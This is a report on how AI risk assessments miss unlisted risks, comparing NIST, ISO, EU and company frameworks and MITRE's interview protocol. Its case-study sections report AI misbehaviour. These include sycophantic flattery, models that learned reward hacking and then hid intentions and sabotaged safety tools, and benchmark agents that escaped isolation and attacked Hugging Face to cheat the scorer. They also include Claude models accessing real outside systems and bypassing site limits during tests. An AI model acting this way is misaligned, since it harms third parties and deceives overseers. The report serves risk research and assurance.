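# Finding AI assurance risks that standard risk frameworks miss

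## How AI risk assessment works and what the standard frameworks cover

AI assurance is the process of discovering, assessing and managing risk over an AI system's life, so that people have grounds to trust the system. This definition closely follows one from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris et al., 2024) adds that the system should operate "effectively to the benefit of its stakeholders". This makes assurance in MITRE's sense much broader than safety engineering, because it also covers systems that do their job badly without hurting anyone.

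Risk assessment is the part of assurance in which people find risks, estimate them and decide which to act on. Assessors usually start from a list of known risk categories because a list is quick to use and gives two assessors some chance of agreeing, but they can miss risks that aren't on it. MITRE's *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)* (Ward, Stanley et al., 2024) addresses this with a structured interview of the people responsible for an AI project, meant to broaden their "aperture on assurance-related risk assessment". The same phrase appears in *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2024), a companion map of assurance needs that MITRE offers as a supplement to whatever framework an organisation already has.

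### Hazards, risks and lists of risks

In a hypothetical example, a city benefits office uses an AI agent, a language model that can take actions as well as write text. The agent reads applications, asks applicants for missing documents and drafts decisions. A caseworker approves each decision before it goes out.

An assurance need is a property that the office must be able to show its system has, such as accuracy or support for the caseworker's own judgment. The assurance risk is the harm that could follow if the system lacks that property. A hazard is a condition or state of the system that can lead to harm. For example, if the drafts read so smoothly that caseworkers stop opening the files behind them, that is a hazard. Harm occurs if a wrong draft then goes through and a family loses its rent support.

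*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two standard definitions of "risk". In ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad. In ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for people who write safety standards, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. If the benefits office's objective is to clear its backlog, applicants who give up halfway do not count against that objective, and may even look like progress. Under the safety definition, their loss counts whatever the office's objective is. This report uses the safety definition from here on because it is the one that matters for finding overlooked harm.

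A risk taxonomy is an ordered list of known risk categories. An unlisted risk is one that fits none of the categories an assessment started from, so the same risk can be listed by one organisation and unlisted by another.

An emergent risk arises from interactions among models, people and institutions, and can't be seen by examining any one of them alone. In the invented office, for example, the agent might promptly and correctly ask every applicant with a gap in their file for proof of rent. Hundreds of tenants then write to the same housing association in the same week. Its two clerks fall behind, the letters reach the benefits office after the deadline, and the agent drafts refusals for missing documents, as the rules require. Neither a test of the agent nor a visit to the housing association would reveal the problem, because the agent makes no errors and the clerks just seem to be having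 a busy month.

Emergent risks are easy to confuse with the "emerging risks" of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report uses "emerging" for risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A new model that helps a novice make a pathogen is an emerging risk in this sense, even if it involves no interaction.

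Coverage is the share of the real risks that an assessment has found. It is hard to measure because nobody knows the total. Open-ended red teaming is adversarial testing that is not limited to a prior list of risk categories.

### Five stages, and the fate of a missed risk

The standards differ in detail, but Ziosi and colleagues describe five core stages that the standards share. The benefits office is used below as an example for each stage.

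1. **Planning.** The team sets the scope, the context, the objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk. The office puts the agent, the caseworkers and the application files in scope. The housing association is outside.
2. **Identification.** The team finds and describes risk sources, possible events, existing controls and consequences. It writes down wrong drafts, leaks of personal data and worse results for applicants who write in a second language.
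3. **Analysis.** For each of these the team gathers evidence and estimates likelihood and consequences.
4. **Evaluation.** The team compares the estimates with its criteria and decides which risks it can accept.
5. **Mitigation.** The team reduces the others until they are acceptable.

The late letters are absent from stage two, so nobody estimates at stage three how many tenants they affect, decides at stage four whether that number is tolerable, or moves the deadline at stage five.

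This makes a missed risk harder for a reviewer to catch than a bad estimate. If the team underestimates how often data leaks happen, the estimate is still in the risk register, where a reviewer can challenge it. The late letters have no entry, so the reviewer has nothing to challenge, and the finished register looks the same as it would if the risk did not exist.

Most standards also call for activities such as monitoring, review and consultation alongside the five stages, so a tenant's complaint could lead the team to return to identification. But by then the harm has begun, and the complaint has to reach someone who connects it with the agent.

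Problems can also start before identification, during planning. Ziosi and colleagues call planning a key step because it determines which impacts get emphasis and which stakeholders the team talks to. In the hypothetical case, the office partly excluded the late letters when it set the scope of its assessment. A more thorough search within that scope might have found a rise in refusals, but probably not the reason for it.

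MITRE's version of the sequence has four steps: discover assurance needs, characterise and prioritise risks, evaluate them, and manage them. Robbins and colleagues compare the first step to hazard identification in other fields, but put more weight on discovery because they consider AI risks less well understood than those of, say, machinery. They want discovery to continue through all four steps. They also point out that when an organisation builds on somebody else's general-purpose model, the model's general risks may already be well understood while the risks it brings to a particular mission are not. The benefits office, for example, would not learn about risks involving rent letters from what its supplier has published about weapons and hacking.

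### What the lists contain

In the United States, the usual starting point is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework from the federal standards institute. It divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Its main list describes a trustworthy AI system as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. An assessor considers what would happen if the system lacked each of these seven characteristics. In 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, whose twelve risk categories are more concrete and include confabulation (confident false output) and dangers in the supply chain of data and components.

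ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), the international guidance standard on AI risk management, adapts ISO 31000 to AI. Its annexes give examples of objectives an organisation may want to protect, such as fairness and maintainability, and of sources of risk, such as the level of automation or the complexity of the environment. Ziosi and colleagues place it among the standards that mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single kind of task. It would be well suited to a program that scores applicants' eligibility, but less suited to an agent that also writes to applicants and chases their documents.

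The European Union has a Code of Practice for companies that provide general-purpose models. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool with which providers can show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models; its chairs drafted it for perhaps five to fifteen companies. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four specified systemic risks:

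- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

The leading developers' own safety frameworks are similar. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. These documents mostly name a few dangerous capabilities and set thresholds for each that trigger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for autonomous AI research. Google DeepMind's covered similar areas and added harmful manipulation.

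The AI Risk Repository at MIT is at the other extreme. Slattery and colleagues launched this public database in 2024 with 777 risks extracted from 43 existing frameworks, and by the end of 2025 it held more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. It classifies each risk by cause (whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment) and by domain, with seven domains that range from discrimination and toxicity to AI system failures. In the first edition, the average framework included risks from only about a third of the 23 subdomains that Slattery and colleagues had derived from all the frameworks together, and the broadest included risks from about 70%. An assessor who uses a single published framework will therefore very likely miss categories that other people have already documented. The repository's own taxonomy also had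 a gap, and its maintainers later added a 24th subdomain for risks from interactions among multiple AI agents.

The invented late letters give a rough test of all these lists.

| Framework | What it lists | Nearest entry for the late letters |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | "Valid and reliable", at a stretch |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Example objectives and risk sources | Complexity of the environment |
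| EU Code, safety chapter | Four specified systemic risks and five broad types | Fundamental rights, but the risk is not systemic in the Code's sense |
| Company frameworks | A few dangerous capabilities | None |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Seven domains, 24 subdomains | Socioeconomic harms, loosely |

A vague entry may help by prompting the right conversation, but an assessor could tick every box in the middle column in good faith without ever phoning the housing association.

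### What the frameworks require for unlisted risks

The people who wrote these frameworks knew that their lists were incomplete, and most of them included something about it.

The NIST framework lists numbered outcomes, called subcategories, under each function. MEASURE 3.1 calls for approaches, staff and documentation to regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated and emergent risks, based on factors such as the system's intended and actual performance in use. MANAGE 2.3 calls for procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk once someone has identified it. Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation also documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. These outcomes are sensible, but an organisation can meet them without searching for risks in any particular way. MEASURE 3.1 relies on performance data, so the benefits office could comply with a quarterly review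 of the agent's accuracy, in which every late-letter refusal would count as correct.

NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the institute to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A topic can therefore be taken off a list by political decision, even if nobody has shown that the risk is gone. If NIST follows that instruction, assessors who start from the new text will no longer find misinformation listed as a risk. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, with SI short for "super intelligence". The draft keeps the four functions. The new title seems to reflect a change of vocabulary more than a narrower subject, because NIST's general topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now has the same heading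 above pictures representing health, energy, cars and manufacturing.

ISO/IEC 23894 takes its risk identification step from ISO 31000, which advises organisations to consider indicators of emerging risks, the limits of their own knowledge, and the biases and assumptions of the people involved. This advice is good, but ISO 31000 includes no test of whether organisations have followed it.

The EU Code goes furthest. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory always takes on the four specified risks and also compiles its own list of other risks that could stem from the model. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also considers incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and anything relevant from the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules. An appendix supplies prompts, which the drafters call non-exhaustive,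 covering 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 features of a model or its setting. These prompts include collusion between AI systems. The signatory then examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk and keeps those that qualify as systemic.

A risk qualifies only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The late letters fail the first test, since a much weaker model could cause them. That limit is reasonable in a code for frontier developers, but it means that the open part of the process will not find the risks of ordinary deployments, so a city cannot rely on its supplier's signature to cover them.

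The Code's other provision that could reveal unlisted risks is Measure 3.2, which requires signatories' model evaluations to include open-ended testing, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This testing belongs to the analysis stage, where signatories study each systemic risk they have already identified, and its purpose is to improve understanding of that risk. Read literally, the measure requires a company to do open-ended testing on cyber offence, for example, but not to test for a danger that nobody has identified yet. Unexpected results can still inform the next round of risk identification, because information about the model is one of the inputs there. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, read the chapter as showing how the EU expects developers to test for "a range of foreseeable harms", which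 seems about right.

The rules on accepting risk are also stricter for the four named risks. A signatory must define measurable tiers for these risks based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The chairs asked the Commission to review the text regularly, for instance every two years. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that signatories and the AI Office were still discussing how to implement specific measures when they met on 17 July 2026, a year after the text was published.

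Among the companies, OpenAI has been the most explicit about looking for unknown risks. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, it promised a continual process for finding unknown categories of catastrophic risk. The 2025 version has five conditions for tracking a capability: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The "measurable" condition is hard for a newly found risk to meet, since nobody builds a measure for a harm before it has been described. OpenAI softens this requirement with a second tier, called research categories, for capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet all five conditions. These documents do not show how thoroughly companies search in practice.

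### Known and unknown risks

Risk managers often use a two-by-two matrix to sort what they know and do not know. It is informally called the Rumsfeld matrix, after Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary who in 2002 spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Others added the fourth category, unknown knowns. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines the four cells by whether people are aware of a risk and whether anyone has solid knowledge of it. It then sorts 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, into those cells.

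| Cell | Meaning | Benchmarks | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | A verified risk that people already monitor | 170 | The agent drafts the wrong amount |
| Known unknown | People expect it and do not yet understand it | 33 | How the agent handles cleverly forged documents |
| Unknown known | The evidence exists, but people here overlook it | 5 | Caseworkers defer to the machine's draft |
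| Unknown unknown | Nobody foresaw it and no data exist | 2 | Nobody can fill this in beforehand |

Some of that imbalance arises because a benchmark is a fixed set of questions, which suits risks that somebody has already described. A count of benchmarks will therefore always favour the top row, and it doesn't show that 81% of all safety work goes there. It is harder to explain why only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with an explicit account of which risks they cover. Someone who sees a good score on one of the others can't easily tell what the test left out.

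Unknown knowns, the risks that people in another field understand but the assessors have overlooked, deserve more attention than they get. Yu and colleagues cite distribution shift, the drop in performance when a model meets data unlike its training data. Machine-learning researchers have studied it for years, but it rarely appears in safety evaluations. In the benefits office, the equivalent risk is that caseworkers trust the draft too much. Human-factors researchers have studied how pilots defer to automation for decades, but nobody on the city's project team had any reason to read their work.

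Which cell a risk falls in depends on who is assessing it. The late letters surprised the office, but a specialist in queues would have quickly recognised the risk, because waiting times jump when a service with fixed capacity receives a burst of requests. The risk was therefore an unknown known, and the office could have found it by talking to such a specialist for an afternoon. No specialist already knows about a real unknown unknown, so the only ways to find it are to probe the system or watch it in use. The office can't tell the two cases apart from the inside, so it has reason to talk to a specialist first and then probe and watch the system as well.

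## How risks escape an assessment built on known categories

Talking to specialists, probing a system and watching it in use all take time, and they help only if the team has been looking for risks in the wrong place. Sometimes the team has already listed the risk but done too little about it. An assessment can miss a risk in four ways, all of which could happen at the fictional benefits office.

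- No category exists for the risk. The agent's letters are so patient that some applicants write back about their debts and their violent partners. The office's register covers wrong drafts, data leaks and unequal treatment, but has no heading for what people confide to a document checker.
- The risk lies outside the boundary that the team drew around the system. The housing association's late letters are an example.
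- The team lists the risk and never tests for it. Worse results for applicants who write in a second language have been in the register since the first meeting, but every test file is in fluent English.
- The team tests for the risk and gives the warning too little weight. During a pilot, two caseworkers mention that they no longer open the files. The drafts are 97% accurate, so the project lead makes a note about training and launches on time.

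Only the first two call for a wider search. For the second-language applicants, the office needs a few dozen test files, and for the unopened files, it needs someone able and willing to delay a launch. A wider search would provide neither, and it would add entries to a register when nobody acts on the existing ones.

After something has gone wrong, documents from before the event usually show how the team missed it. But a large AI company publishes thousands of pages about its models, and almost any harm appears somewhere in them, so it is more useful to check whether the process that governed the decision covered the risk and included a test for it.

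### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The service had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

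OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the launch. The company ran the model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and some high-stakes topics such as suicide. In-house experts also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

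OpenAI had listed the risk. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this work had yet led to a test that new models had to take before launch.

This is also a case of a neglected warning, because the testers were uneasy about the model. OpenAI had to choose between a few subjective impressions and good numbers from datasets and users. It went with the numbers and later, with the benefit of hindsight, described this as "the wrong call". OpenAI does not report how often its testers find a model slightly off that then turns out fine, so it is hard to know how many good launches a more cautious rule would have delayed.

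A dedicated sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch either. At the time, OpenAI used its measures of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases, and a sycophancy score could easily have been used the same way. The new test seems less important than the company's promise, made after the rollback, to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even if the only evidence is qualitative and user tests look good.

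Organisations have familiar reasons to discount this kind of warning, and adding risk categories doesn't remove them. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) lists optimism bias, anchoring on the first estimate, and incentives, since a higher risk rating may delay deployment or require money for controls. It also cites research on "normalized deviance", the gradual acceptance of lower safety standards through many small decisions to carry on.

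OpenAI's early view was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, and the company believes that the changes weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. A good sycophancy test on the finished model could have caught the problem even if nobody had foreseen that interaction. A wider search for risks would have been more useful for finding out how people used the product. OpenAI writes that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus, so the assessment's scope was to that extent out of date.

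### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the closest of the three cases to a risk without a category. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose sample answers contained undisclosed security holes. On a set of questions they had selected that were unrelated to coding, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, so the bad code alone does not explain it.

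Before publication, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results with the real ones mixed in, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising.

A risk can be unlisted in practice even if the harm it leads to has a well-known name. Misalignment had been a category for many years, but the lists did not include the route from a narrow flaw in coding data to hostile answers about humanity. A company that trained a model on sloppy code would have had good reason to test the code the model wrote, but little reason to ask it about slavery. None of the capabilities tracked in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would have prompted that question either.

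Later work found similar effects under conditions closer to ordinary training. In November 2025, Anthropic published a paper about a model it had trained on real coding environments from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The paper's title attributes the change to reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the assigned task.

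In a follow-up described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. They then put it in simulated scenarios where another language model played the outside world. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic gives no rates in this summary, so it is better evidence that the training increased misbehavior than of how much.

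Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk put sycophancy and test-hardcoding (writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem) out of scope. Stating the exclusion openly was good practice, because readers can then ask who covers the rest. But test-hardcoding is a form of cheating, and these later experiments suggest that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more willing to do things that look a lot like sabotage. The report therefore seems to have excluded a cause of the risk it was assessing.

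By 2026, Anthropic had listed the risk but could still miss it in other ways. In February, the company discarded three days of a training run after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The overlooked warnings concerned a risk closely related to the one that had surprised researchers in the coding experiment little more than a year earlier. A wider search would have been useful in 2025, but by 2026 the company needed stricter rules for dismissing flags, which it says it is now tightening.

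### Evaluations that harmed outsiders

Evaluations, which assessors normally think of as a way to measure risk, can also cause harm. In 2026, several did so because the models under test acted on real systems that belonged to other people.

The largest case began in early July, when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark scored them so that they could cheat.

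Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They could also have cheated without attacking anyone. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark asked for, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented that check.

METR's team of three worked at OpenAI for six days and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The counts are therefore approximate, but the overall story is fairly well supported. One of the investigators later wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

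OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that across six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The models were doing a standard security exercise against a fictional target. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

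The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest carried on even after identifying the systems as real in its written reasoning. The second considered the possibility but convinced itself that it was in a simulation after all. This is roughly the reverse of the better-known problem of models noticing that they are being tested. The newest stopped, although later than Anthropic would have liked.

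Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. For most evaluations, Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of transcripts, automatically and after the runs had finished. The earliest incidents happened in April, and the company found them in late July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

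The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its own tests, but it had given the model internet access on purpose. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told its models to avoid the internet and did not yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real.

The problem also extended beyond security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the cases it has found so far much less severe than the summer's incidents, with minimal real-world effects. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During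 Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic had already listed the behaviour involved in the incidents. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of one of the models involved, and the summary of that model's risks includes a "willingness to perform misaligned actions" to complete tasks. After the incidents, Anthropic identified two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had described both in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

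It had not applied this knowledge to the tests themselves. As Anthropic acknowledges, a test range may appear low-risk when all its targets are fictional. The company had even moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring as part of a large security programme. But "what this work missed was evaluations", Anthropic wrote in August, especially those run by third parties. An assessor who had asked what the test equipment could reach, and whose job it was to check, would have had a good chance of finding the problem.

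On 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By 31 August, it was describing them as both. The diagnosis affects the remedy, because sealing the test environment would be enough only if the fault was purely operational. If the models' known recklessness also contributed, a better seal would contain the problem without fixing it, and the company had given too little weight to its own findings.

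The new precautions reflect both explanations. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to check that the test environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the tasks can be solved, state in the instructions what is off limits, and monitor runs as they happen. It is also still working to fix training environments that reward cheating.

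### What twelve companies have committed to

Risks without a category and risks outside the boundary both call for a wider search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the leading developers have committed to one. It scores the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study first appeared in December 2025 and comes from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

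Two of the criteria concern unknown risks. To score well on them, a company must commit to a process dedicated to finding such risks before it deploys a frontier model. It must also describe the searchers' expertise, resources, time and access, and explain why these are adequate. An internal process counts for 70% of the score and an external one for 30%. The search can cover new domains of risk or new routes to harm within a known domain, so a process capable of discovering emergent misalignment would qualify.

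Each criterion is scored from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. On unknown risks, nine of the twelve companies scored 0%: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Amazon scored 10%. G42 and NVIDIA scored 7%, because they got 10% for an internal process and nothing for an external one. All three companies earned their points for minor remarks. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might turn up novel risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks".

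These scores describe written commitments, and practice may be better. OpenAI writes that it uses red teaming on frontier models partly to "uncover potential new risks", yet its framework scored 0%. Anthropic published research on open-ended red teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because they could not tell whether the practice had continued. They also point out that the version of OpenAI's framework they scored no longer included its original promise to keep looking for new categories of risk. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that nobody searches for new risks, but much better evidence that outsiders have no written commitment to hold these companies to and might not find out if one of them stopped searching.

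Companies also explain these boundaries poorly. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they exclude certain risks. Cohere did explain that it excludes autonomy and self-replication because studies of these risks are methodologically immature. That reason is understandable, but it would nearly always exclude a newly discovered risk, because nobody has had time to study it properly.

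The companies did somewhat better on finding and handling novel risks after deployment. Meta scored 63%, G42 and Cohere each scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less.

The scoring involves judgment. One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, a potential conflict of interest that the study discloses, though the connection did little for G42's score on unknown risks. Unknown risks make up a fifth of the marks for risk identification, which is a quarter of the total, so a company could ignore them and still score 95% overall. No company came close to that, and the median was 18%.

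The frameworks also keep changing. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs during the study, and some commitments in both became vaguer. Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed, so the 0% applies to version 2.2 and not to the current policy. In version 3, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it published extensive reasons for doing so. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. This gives outsiders more chances to notice a gap, though regular reporting is not in itself a search for unknown risks.

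### The argument for keeping fixed categories

The study of the twelve companies is a good argument for continuing to rely on lists. Stelling and colleagues could compare the companies, and show that nearly all of them had the same gap, only because they asked every company the same 65 questions. If they had read each framework without a fixed list of questions, they might have learned interesting things about each one, but the zeros would have been much harder to see.

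Murphy and Matthews argue more generally that assessors should replace guesses about likelihood and impact with 64 factors, grouped into seven categories, that people can observe and document. For example, instead of estimating how likely a biased outcome is, an assessor checks whether anyone has tested for bias, how varied the affected population is, and how often similar incidents have happened before. Another person can audit the answers later. The approach is mainly for organisations outside the technology industry, where few people understand both AI and risk management. A hospital may have clinicians who know the medical risks and data scientists who know the model, but nobody who knows both. Telling such a team to look for anything unexpected would give them little guidance.

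Fixed categories also make it easier to hold companies accountable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, and it is much easier to show that a company skipped a named test than that it didn't look hard enough for unlisted risks. For an open search, a company can still commit to a number of staff, a period of time and a level of access, all of which an auditor can check, though it can't sensibly promise that the search will find something.

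Looking for unlisted risks takes time and money away from work on listed ones, some of which are already hurting people. For the ChatGPT update, a sycophancy test that could block the launch would probably have been cheaper and more reliable than an open-ended search. A team that has not tested for the main risks on its own list should usually do that first.

A list of risks can look complete when it isn't. Murphy and Matthews state that their taxonomy is illustrative, not exhaustive. But caveats like this tend to get lost once an assessor has filled in every row and added up a score, because the executive who receives the score sees a finished assessment. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes a related point about model tests. When the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on a set of evaluations that somebody built, and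 the claim is only as sound as those evaluations.

This false sense of completeness can also make people discount warnings. OpenAI's testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong, while many test results were good. Those results looked like evidence about the whole model, but none of them measured the behaviour that bothered the testers. Their unease might have been harder to dismiss if the summary had listed sycophancy as untested.

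An assessor can add that kind of line with little effort and still keep the list. In the invented benefits office, the assessor might note in the register that nobody has spoken to any landlords and that every test file was in fluent English. The first entry is a reason to search more widely, and the second is a reason to write some new test files this week.

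## Interviewing project teams against a map of assurance needs

Assessors can write down only the gaps that somebody notices. They can help a project team notice more by showing it a broad list of the properties an AI system may need and asking about each one. MITRE's Risk Discovery Protocol is an interview of this kind. Its list is the AI Assurance Landscape, a map with "Trustworthy AI" at the top, 11 categories below that, and 66 specific assurance needs within them.

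### How MITRE built the map

The map synthesizes existing lists. In *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) report finding about 50 documents with some scheme for AI assurance, nearly all available by mid-2023, and picking out the ten most comprehensive.

They started with two of the ten frameworks: the NIST framework and *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten et al., 2020), a review of 36 sets of AI principles that grouped 47 principles into eight themes. From these they drew up a first list of concepts. When a framework put two ideas under one heading, they defined each separately, and they chose a single name where frameworks used different words for the same idea. They then went through the other eight in the same way, checked their definitions against established standards and academic literature, and sorted the concepts into categories.

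AI experts reviewed the result and stakeholders tried it out, although Ward and colleagues report no results from that trial. Finally, the team drew more frameworks at random from the rest of the 50 and compared them with the map until another framework led to no changes. This is a good stopping rule for covering what the frameworks of 2023 contained, but it can't show whether those frameworks left something out.

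The splitting was necessary because frameworks draw the lines between ideas in different places.

| Idea | Fjeld and colleagues | NIST | MITRE's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | With security | On its own | A category |
| Security | With safety | With resilience | A category |
| Resilience | Part of safety and security | With security | A specific need in three categories |
| Transparency | With explainability | With accountability | A specific need in seven categories |

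Suppose the agent in the invented benefits office stops working for three days. A security officer who groups resilience with security, as NIST does, will probably ask whether an attacker caused the outage and how to restore the system. MITRE's map lists "Resilient" under Secure, Effective and Safe, with a different description each time. Under Secure, it covers recovery from attacks and accidents. Under Effective, it leads the interviewer to ask whether caseworkers can carry on by hand, and under Safe, whether anyone will lose their home during the outage.

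Because of such repeats, the 66 needs have only about 50 different names, so the total makes the map look somewhat more varied than it is. But the repeats are useful, because the same name can mean different things depending on where it appears. "Transparent" under Private means telling applicants what happens to their data, while under Governable it means giving overseers the information they need to do their job.

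The map also highlights some needs that are easy to miss in the NIST framework. Human control of technology is one of Fjeld and colleagues' eight themes but not one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and related ideas are spread across several parts of the NIST framework. MITRE has a category for it, called Human-Empowered, with eight specific needs. One of these, "Responsive", has no counterpart in either starting framework. It means that people can question the system and promptly get answers from it and about it.

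### Describing the system

Ward and colleagues wrote the protocol for MITRE's own AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, but they want "any responsible party given minimal context" to be able to run it. The process starts when someone brings the lab a worry about an AI system, or a problem that AI might solve. The lab emails this person some questions and collects background documents. It then holds the interview in at least two sittings, preferably three, so the interviewers have time to review the material in between. After most answers, the interviewers repeat what they heard, in the person's own words where possible, and ask whether they got it right.

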